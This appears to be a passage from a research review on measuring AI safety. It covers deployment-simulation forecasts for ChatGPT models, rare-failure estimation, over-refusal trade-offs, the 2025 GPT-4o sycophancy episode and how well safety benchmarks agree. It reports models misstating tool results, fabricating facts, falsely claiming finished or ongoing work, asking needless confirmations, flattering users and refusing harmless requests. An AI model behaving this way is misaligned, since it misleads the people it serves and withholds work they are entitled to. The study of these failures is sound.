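A forecast can be wrong because users' conversations changed or because the simulation didn't reproduce the real product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own period of use. The ratio of the forecast to the production rate then splits into two factors:

forecast / production = (forecast / replay on own conversations) × (replay on own conversations / production)

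The factor in the first bracket reflects the change in conversations, because both replays use the same model and simulation. The other factor reflects imperfect replay, because the model and the period are the same. For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from imperfect replay. With perfect replay, the worst error across all 20 categories would have been about 2.5 times instead of 21 times. The researchers suspect that the main cause was generating the replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a difference they say they have since fixed.

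The published figures for the two earlier models show that the balance differs between hate and harassment:

| Per 100,000 turns | Forecast | Replay on own conversations | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, GPT-5.1 | 20.2 | 37.9 | 38.0 |
| Hate, GPT-5.2 | 27.6 | 14.3 | 17.8 |
| Harassment, GPT-5.1 | 38.6 | 34.2 | 70.4 |
| Harassment, GPT-5.2 | 29.2 | 37.6 | 56.0 |

For hate, the replay was fairly accurate, and most of the error came from changes in the conversations. For GPT-5.2, the two errors partly cancelled out, which made the forecast look better than it was. For harassment, the replay caused more of the error because it found only half of GPT-5.1's harassing replies and two-thirds of GPT-5.2's. Better software could therefore improve the harassment forecasts a lot but would probably improve the hate forecasts only a little.

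If a replay is consistently too low, a developer can correct for it by using only the relative change between the two models:

adjusted forecast = old model's production rate × (new model's replay rate / old model's replay rate)

Both replays use the old model's conversations. For harassment, this correction would have given forecasts of 44.9 for GPT-5.1, 60.1 for GPT-5.2 and 54.4 for GPT-5.4, each closer to the measured rate than the original forecast. For hate, it would have raised the GPT-5.4 forecast from 25.1 to 31.2, but it would not have improved the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Such a correction is easy to find with hindsight, so it needs testing on new releases.

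Changes in the conversations people have with a model are harder to correct for. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling only the most recent conversations, because rates can drift considerably while a model is in use. This wouldn't help if a new model attracted different users or made new kinds of work possible.

Tools create another difficulty because the web pages and files a model uses may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an untested model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. For coding work by its own staff, OpenAI had another language model simulate the tools' responses. A judge comparing real and simulated work mistook the simulated version for the real one 49.5% of the time when the simulating model had the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time and records of past tool use. Without those aids, the figure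 was 11.6%.

### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has used deployment simulation for two later models, but it does not appear to have published a check of its ChatGPT forecasts for either. In its April 2026 card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI called the method "still experimental" and acknowledged that some estimates were significantly biased. The forecasts were for the model without ChatGPT's other safeguards, so OpenAI expected lower rates in actual use. OpenAI later changed its method, so these forecasts could not be checked fairly.

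The July card for GPT-5.6 reports that when OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the rates for disallowed content were typically within a factor of 1.2 of the real rates, and most of the differences were small enough to be chance. This is encouraging after the earlier trouble with harassment, but it tests only the replay, not whether a forecast stays accurate when what users type changes.

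OpenAI compared its simulations of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, and treated a change as significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 10% of the time. It did not adjust for testing many categories, so we would expect about one false positive for every ten categories with no real change.

The closest thing to a check of the forecast against later use comes from coding work inside OpenAI. The simulation suggested that Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored its staff's use of Sol. But this was not a pure forecast, because some of the replayed conversations came from staff who were already using an early version of Sol. The comparison also did not cover toxic language.

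### Using public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay private ChatGPT conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested whether public ones could be used instead. They took 100,000 random conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024, and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last reply. They then compared the results with ChatGPT's production rates. The WildChat estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They also correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

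These are good results for conversations that were two to three years old, but an error by a factor of 2.44 is too large for many purposes. It could make a true rate of 39 hateful turns per 100,000 appear as 16 or 95. An outside researcher could easily miss a change like the rise in hate in ChatGPT between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which was by a factor of 2.2.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report a larger version of the experiment that adds two older models, o3 and GPT-5, so their figures are not directly comparable with those above. In 95% of cases, the WildChat estimate was within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. Within each category, ranking the five models by WildChat estimate agreed moderately with ranking them by production rate (average rank correlation 0.57).

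The estimates had errors about 37 times as large in six categories as in the others. The six include lying about tools and claiming to have finished work that isn't done. Sheahan and Carroll link them to agentic work, in which a model uses tools or carries out long tasks. The larger errors are unsurprising because WildChat consists mostly of short chats without tools.

Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which the graders use to detect some kinds of deception. Hiding it raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1 in the three-model study and from 3.6 to 4.0 in the five-model study. This shouldn't matter for hate or harassment, because the graders don't use the reasoning for disallowed content. A more relevant problem is that OpenAI generated the WildChat replies with its full set of product safeguards, which outsiders testing through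 the API may not be able to reproduce.

Public conversations could still make companies easier to compare, because every model would get the same prompts. Sheahan and Carroll tried this with 15 models from four companies, using GPT-5.4 to flag misaligned behaviour of any kind. For the 11 models that also had results from Petri, Anthropic's automated test of alignment, the two rankings were almost identical. But Petri is itself a test, and nobody has published production rates from the other companies to show whether either ranking is right.

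### Failures too rare to sample

Deployment simulation can't measure failures that hardly ever occur in the sample. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Hateful replies are common enough for OpenAI to count, but developers need other methods for rarer failures.

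Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a small test. For each prompt, they measure the probability p that a reply shows the harmful behaviour, and convert it to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

They then take the ten prompts with the highest scores and fit a straight line:

log(share of prompts scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

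Extending the line gives the score that only one prompt in 100,000 would exceed, even if the test contained only 1,000 prompts. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs, predicts a straight line for many distributions but not all. With only ten points, the forecast also depends heavily on which prompts the test happened to include.

The researchers tested the method on Claude models with requests for help making dangerous substances. From 900 prompts, they forecast the highest probability of harmful output among 90,000 prompts, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. In most of these experiments, they measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate, rather than the probability of any harmful reply.

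The production rate depends on all prompts, not just the riskiest one. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output among many prompts, but with 1,000 test prompts, these forecasts were off by an average factor of about 20. All their forecasts assume that the test prompts and the real ones come from the same distribution, so the method can't correct for a benchmark that differs from real use. It may also fail if users adapt their requests to get around refusals.

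Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost of measuring p for a single prompt. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful replies more likely, sample from the altered model, and then correct for the alteration:

p ≈ (1/k) Σᵢ h(yᵢ) · P(yᵢ) / Q(yᵢ)

Here yᵢ is one of k replies from the altered model, and h(yᵢ) is 1 if a grader judges it harmful and 0 otherwise. P(yᵢ) and Q(yᵢ) are the chances that the original and altered models, respectively, would write that exact reply. Suppose the grader judges 100 of 1,000 replies from the altered model harmful, and the original model is 10,000 times less likely to write each of those 100. The estimate is then 100 × 0.0001 / 1,000, or one in 100,000. Sampling directly from the original model would take about 100,000 replies to find one harmful reply.

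On five small open models, this method matched estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. Testing one reply per prompt can miss most of the requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each gave harmful replies to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when the researchers took only each model's most likely reply. After 10,000 replies per request, Llama had given at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

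Grader errors could inflate such figures. If a grader wrongly flagged one clean reply in 10,000, about 63% of requests would get at least one false flag in 10,000 replies. The actual grader probably made fewer errors than that, since it flagged at least one OLMo 3 7B reply on only 17.9% of requests, but it may have made more errors on the other models.

Small changes in wording greatly changed the estimated chance of a harmful reply. When a user asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, the chance for Microsoft's Phi-4 was about five in a trillion. For the riskiest of 25 rewordings, none designed as an attack, it was 0.15%. Even a very precise estimate for one benchmark prompt may therefore be a poor guide to how a model handles the same request when thousands of users word it differently.

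Angell and colleagues' method requires access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), so outsiders can't use it on closed models such as GPT-5.4. They tested it only on single messages and on models that don't reason before answering, using prompts that were fairly likely to cause trouble. To estimate a production rate, they would have to apply the method to a realistic mix of ordinary prompts, which they suggest as future work.

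Williams and colleagues suggest doing something similar with deployment simulation, by replaying more of the conversations that seem likely to go wrong and giving each one less weight. This could reduce the number of replays needed to measure rare failures. But it would miss failures that arise only when people use a new model in new ways, because earlier conversations would not include those uses.

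## When harmlessness improves, do other safety-relevant behaviours improve too?

Harmlessness and other safety-relevant behaviours sometimes improve together, but not reliably. Two models with the same toxicity score can respond very differently to harmful requests. In Gugg and colleagues' tests of chat models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B both gave toxic replies to 5.9% of the toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, about 13 replies each. But Llama carried out 7 of HarmBench's 200 harmful requests, while Mistral carried out 178.

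The toxicity scores come from only about 220 prompts, so the two models' true rates could differ by roughly four percentage points. That is still far smaller than the 85.5-point gap on HarmBench.

The two benchmarks test different behaviour, so a developer could train a model to refuse requests for weapons instructions without changing how it continues an insult.

Across the study's five models, toxicity rankings on the toxic prompts had a rank correlation of only 0.16 with HarmBench rankings, but 0.74 with rankings on Do-Not-Answer, which also consists of harmful requests. Five models are too few to distinguish either figure from chance. The comparison of Llama and Mistral shows that toxicity does not always track help with harmful requests, but it does not show how often they differ.

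### Changes from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4

Some behaviours can also become more common while others become less common when a developer releases a new version of a model. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 behaviours in ChatGPT. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, including hate and harassment, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty. When GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-5.2, 13 of the 20 became more common and seven less common.

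The table shows some of the changes, per 100,000 turns. The middle column comes from the deployment simulation, in which GPT-5.4 replied to messages that users had sent to GPT-5.2.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in production | GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's conversations | GPT-5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
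| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Claims of background work | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |

"Lying about tools" means misstating what a tool returned or inventing a result. "Emotional reliance" means encouraging a harmful dependence on the model. A model claims background work when it tells the user it is still working after it has stopped. Needless confirmation, which the researchers call "confirmation hacking", means asking the user to confirm or clarify something instead of doing the task.

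Hateful output more than doubled and false reports about tools more than tripled, while help with violence fell by about a third and needless confirmation fell by more than half. A reader could not have inferred from the increase in hateful output which of the other behaviours had got worse.

Most of these changes are too large to be due to chance. The falls in violent wrongdoing and in claims of background work are the least certain, because GPT-5.2's rates for them amount to only about 50 and 32 replies in the sample.

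The middle column helps to show whether the model or its users caused a change. GPT-5.4 misreported tool results almost as often on GPT-5.2's conversations as it later did in production, so changes in users' requests can't explain most of the increase. The simulation's imperfect reproduction of tools could have caused some false reports, but the close match with production makes it less likely to explain the whole rise. The simulation predicted a slight fall in emotional reliance, but the rate rose by a factor of 2.5, so either users' conversations had changed or the simulation missed something.

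Hate and violent wrongdoing moved in opposite directions in all three releases. This is only weak evidence of a trade-off between toxic language and harmful help, because two unrelated behaviours would do the same in one case out of eight. If the eight other categories that OpenAI measures with Challenging Prompts moved independently, there would be about a two-in-three chance that at least one of them would move in the opposite direction to hate every time.

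Harassment, extremism and sexual content involving minors moved in the same direction as hate in all three releases. Across all eight other categories, this happened in 14 of 24 cases (58%), so the change in hate predicted the direction of other disallowed content only slightly better than chance.

### What preference training improves

We might expect different behaviours to improve together partly because developers often train them together. If people prefer polite, truthful and fair replies, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's preferences, might improve all three qualities.

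Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, measured toxicity, stereotypical bias, machine ethics (judgments about right and wrong), truthfulness and privacy in models trained on general-purpose preference data. Preference training did not automatically improve these properties, and it often made some of them worse.

One possible reason is that people judge the whole reply when they choose which one they prefer. Suppose they compare two answers to a medical question, one warm and confident, the other hesitant but more accurate. They may prefer the first unless they check the facts. Training on many such choices would make the model warmer and more confident, and could also make it less truthful. The toxicity score might not change, because neither answer was abusive.

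Li and colleagues also adapted influence functions to this kind of training. An influence function estimates how much a single training example changed a model's behaviour, without having to retrain the model with that example left out. They used this method to estimate how the training data affected results on each of their benchmarks. A developer could use such estimates to look for examples that reduce both toxicity and truthfulness, and then decide whether to keep them.

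These experiments used general-purpose data, so they don't show that honesty and harmlessness must conflict. A developer might improve every property by collecting separate examples for each and measuring each one during training. It would need those separate measurements to know whether it had succeeded.

### Refusing too much

The best-documented downside of a better harmlessness score is over-refusal, in which a model declines harmless requests. A model that has learned to refuse anything about killing may refuse to explain how to kill a frozen program.

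Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, some of which measure refusal of harmful requests and some refusal of harmless ones. Models that refused more harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones too. With better scores on both kinds of benchmark meaning better behaviour, the average rank correlation between them was −0.42. It changed only to −0.48 when a different language model graded several of these benchmarks.

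The trade-off may be weakening. The correlation was −0.51 among the 27 models released before October 2024 and −0.30 among the 26 released later. Better training could explain this, though the groups are small and contain different kinds of models.

A correlation of −0.42 also allows for many exceptions. GPT-6 Astra's results on biology requests fit the trade-off, but Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 combines high harmlessness with low over-refusal.

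A small increase in over-refusal can affect many more users than the harmlessness improvement that comes with it. Suppose that 0.1% of requests are harmful, and that an update raises the refusal rate from 95% to 99% for harmful requests and from 0.1% to 0.3% for harmless ones. Per 100,000 requests, the model would help with 4 fewer harmful ones and refuse about 200 more harmless ones. The update could still be worthwhile if the harmful requests were dangerous enough, but the harmlessness score would show only the benefit.

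### A failure outside the tests

Sycophancy, which means pleasing the user at the expense of honesty or good advice, can increase without any abusive replies. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

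*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, reproduces the company's first explanation, which was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. ChatGPT users can rate a reply thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI uses these ratings in training. People may well give a thumbs-up to a reply that tells them they are right, even if the advice later turns out badly.

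OpenAI's tests did not stop the release. The programmer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's admission that its offline evaluations, which test a model before users get it, "generally looked good", especially those of behaviour. OpenAI had also run A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one. Willison thinks the biggest mistake was trusting these results over the impressions of people who had tried the model.

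A benchmark of hateful or dangerous requests would probably have missed the problem. If a user says they plan to quit their job in a rage and the model calls it brave, the reply contains no abuse and the user hasn't asked for anything forbidden. OpenAI still considered the behaviour a safety concern because it could affect mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour.

The episode shows that a model can pass a developer's existing tests while getting worse in a way those tests don't measure well. It doesn't show that training for harmlessness makes models sycophantic. By 2026, OpenAI was tracking related behaviours in production, including emotional reliance and the reinforcement of delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. The rate of such reinforcement rose from 3.5 per 100,000 turns with GPT-5.2 to 5.2 with GPT-5.4.

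### Evidence for a common factor

Some results suggest that models that are safer in one way tend to be safer in many others. Most strikingly, Sheahan and Carroll found that results from WildChat and Petri agreed. The WildChat test used replies to 10,000 ordinary conversations, whereas Petri creates artificial conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour, such as deceiving people or undermining oversight.

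The two rankings of 11 models had a correlation of 0.973 and put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Assuming there were no ties, moving one model two places would make the rankings identical.

The agreement is surprising because the WildChat conversations are ordinary. About 67% contain at most two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting. It is hard to see how a model's reply to a greeting could indicate whether it would deceive its developers.

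Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations. One is that a model has a general tendency towards safe behaviour, which shows in ordinary conversations and also determines how it acts when the stakes are high. The other, which they describe as more cautious, is that common faults have a large effect on Petri's overall scores too. A model that invents facts, follows instructions badly or refuses the wrong requests could lose points on both tests. The agreement between them would then be weak evidence about rare and serious misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure which explanation is correct.

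A third possibility is that both rankings partly follow release dates. The researchers found similar trends over time in both sets of results. If developers have been improving their models in many separate ways, newer models would do better on both tests even if the improvements were otherwise unrelated.

Another concern is that the WildChat grader, GPT-5.4, may favour replies from other OpenAI models. When the researchers replaced it with o3, only 5 of the 105 pairs among the 15 models they had tested on WildChat switched order. But o3 is also an OpenAI model and could have the same preference.

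Otherwise separate safety scores could also rise together because models become more capable in general. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety benchmarks with measures of general capability and training compute across dozens of chat models. Many of the safety scores correlated strongly with capability. The title refers to the risk that developers will present ordinary gains in capability as progress in safety.

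If two safety scores are related only through capability, the correlation between them is the product of their correlations with capability:

r(A, B) = r(A, capability) × r(B, capability)

Suppose that truthfulness and harmlessness scores each have a correlation of 0.8 with capability but are otherwise unrelated. They would then have a correlation of 0.64 with each other, and a developer who saw this might wrongly expect harmlessness training to make a model more truthful.

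A low correlation with capability does not guarantee that a safety benchmark is good, as *Safetywashing* also points out. A benchmark that scored models at random would have no correlation with capability but would be useless.

### Which safety benchmarks agree with each other

If harmlessness were a single property, different tests of it should rank models similarly. Desai and colleagues examined this using two ideas from the social sciences. A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same thing, and discriminant validity if it agrees less with measures of different things. For example, a bathroom scale's readings should agree closely with another scale's and less closely with a tape measure's.

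The usual method compares a new measure with one that researchers already trust. Few AI benchmarks have earned that trust, so Desai and colleagues compared whole groups of benchmarks instead. They sorted 17 capability benchmarks into four groups, such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 safety benchmarks into seven:

- refusal
- over-refusal
- safety detection (recognising unsafe text)
- bias
- ethics
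- privacy
- unsafe behaviour

They then dropped eight benchmarks, four because the models' scores were too similar and four because the answer format distorted the results. For each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks, they calculated how similarly the two ranked the models.

Capability benchmarks with the same label correlated with each other more strongly than safety benchmarks with the same label did, by 0.29 on average. The gap was larger among newer models (0.38) than among older ones (0.21). Benchmarks of refusal, bias and safety detection often had near-zero or negative correlations with others of the same label. A model that ranks high on one refusal benchmark may therefore rank in the middle on another.

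The researchers also looked at answers to individual questions. In a standard model from educational testing, the chance that a language model m gives the right answer to question i is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θₘ − bᵢ)))

Here θₘ is the model's ability and bᵢ is the difficulty of the question. For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues fitted this formula twice, once with a single ability for both benchmarks and once with a separate ability for each. If separate abilities predict the answers much better, the two benchmarks probably measure different things.

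They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Using separate abilities for benchmarks with the same label raised the AUC by an average of 0.012 for capability benchmarks and 0.032 for safety benchmarks. The largest gain for any pair of labels was 0.062, between refusal and over-refusal benchmarks, so a single "safety ability" describes how models behave on those two particularly poorly.

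A test's format often affected how it ranked models more than its subject did. Benchmarks graded by a language model tended to rank models similarly, and sharing this grading method predicted agreement better than sharing a label did. One multiple-choice refusal benchmark ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal benchmarks with written answers. Two harmlessness scores may therefore rise together partly because the tests share a format.

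Some benchmarks also appear to measure something other than what they are named for. BBQ, the multiple-choice test of social bias, includes questions that can't be answered from the text. In one, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model has to say who is strong. Choosing John could reflect a stereotype or poor reasoning. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to rankings on other bias benchmarks. Developers who report a bias result for a new model often report only BBQ accuracy, and a gain in it may mean only that the model reasons better.

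Scores on benchmarks of privacy and unsafe behaviour had strong negative correlations with capability. One of the unsafe-behaviour benchmarks, WMDP, uses multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and cyber weapons to measure dangerous knowledge. A more capable model answers more of these questions correctly and so scores as less safe, unless it refuses to respond. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to answer 666 of 1,000 WMDP questions, and the researchers counted those refusals as wrong answers.

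Weak agreement doesn't prove that safety benchmarks are badly made. Desai and colleagues compare the problem to the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns. It combines five signs of health, and the total can be useful even if the signs don't rise and fall together. Harmlessness may also combine several distinct parts. If so, an overall score can still be informative, but we shouldn't expect the other parts to improve just because one does.

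The study offers little evidence about toxic output. The researchers stopped collecting results on RealToxicityPrompts because the models' scores were too close together, and none of the 48 remaining benchmarks directly measures how often a model writes toxic text. One of them, Civil Comments, tests whether a model recognises toxic comments, but a model could do that well and still write them.

### Why overall rankings can agree while behaviours diverge

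The choice of models may explain why WildChat and Petri agree almost perfectly while the changes from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 are mixed. The first comparison covers models from several companies, and the second covers successive versions from one company. General quality can vary a lot across companies and years, but it may vary much less between two versions released a few months apart.

Suppose the difference between two models on any safety test has two parts. G is the difference in general quality, which affects every test, and S is a difference specific to that test. If the specific parts are unrelated to each other and to G, and vary equally on both tests, the correlation between the differences on two tests is

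ρ = Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(S))

Here Var is the variance, which measures how widely a quantity varies from one pair of models to the next. If the differences follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve), the chance that both tests favour the same model is

P(same direction) = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

With Var(S) set to 1, the results for a large and a small variation in general quality are:

| Models compared | Var(G) | Correlation | Chance that both tests favour the same model |
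|---|---|---|---|
| Very different in general quality | 16 | 0.94 | 89% |
| Similar in general quality | 0.25 | 0.20 | 56% |

The specific differences are equally large in both rows, but general quality hides them in the first row and has little effect in the second. The variances are invented, but the results resemble the real ones, in which WildChat and Petri agreed on 96% of pairs and other kinds of disallowed content moved in the same direction as hate in 58% of cases. The calculation shows that both findings can be true, but it doesn't prove that this is the reason.

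Scores are also more likely to agree when they combine many behaviours. The correlation of 0.973 is for misaligned behaviour of any kind. When Sheahan and Carroll ranked models on one behaviour at a time, they found only moderate agreement between WildChat and production.

The production rates show that toxic output would contribute little to an overall score. The rates for all 20 behaviours add up to about 1,206 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.2 and 1,444 for GPT-5.4, a rise of 20%, though some replies may be counted more than once. For GPT-5.4, more than half of the total comes from fabricating facts, presenting uncertain information as certain and claiming to have finished work that isn't done. Hate and harassment together make up 7%. If hate had stayed at GPT-5.2's rate, GPT-5.4's total would have been 1.5% lower, so an overall score could rank the two models correctly without showing that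 the rate of hateful output had doubled.
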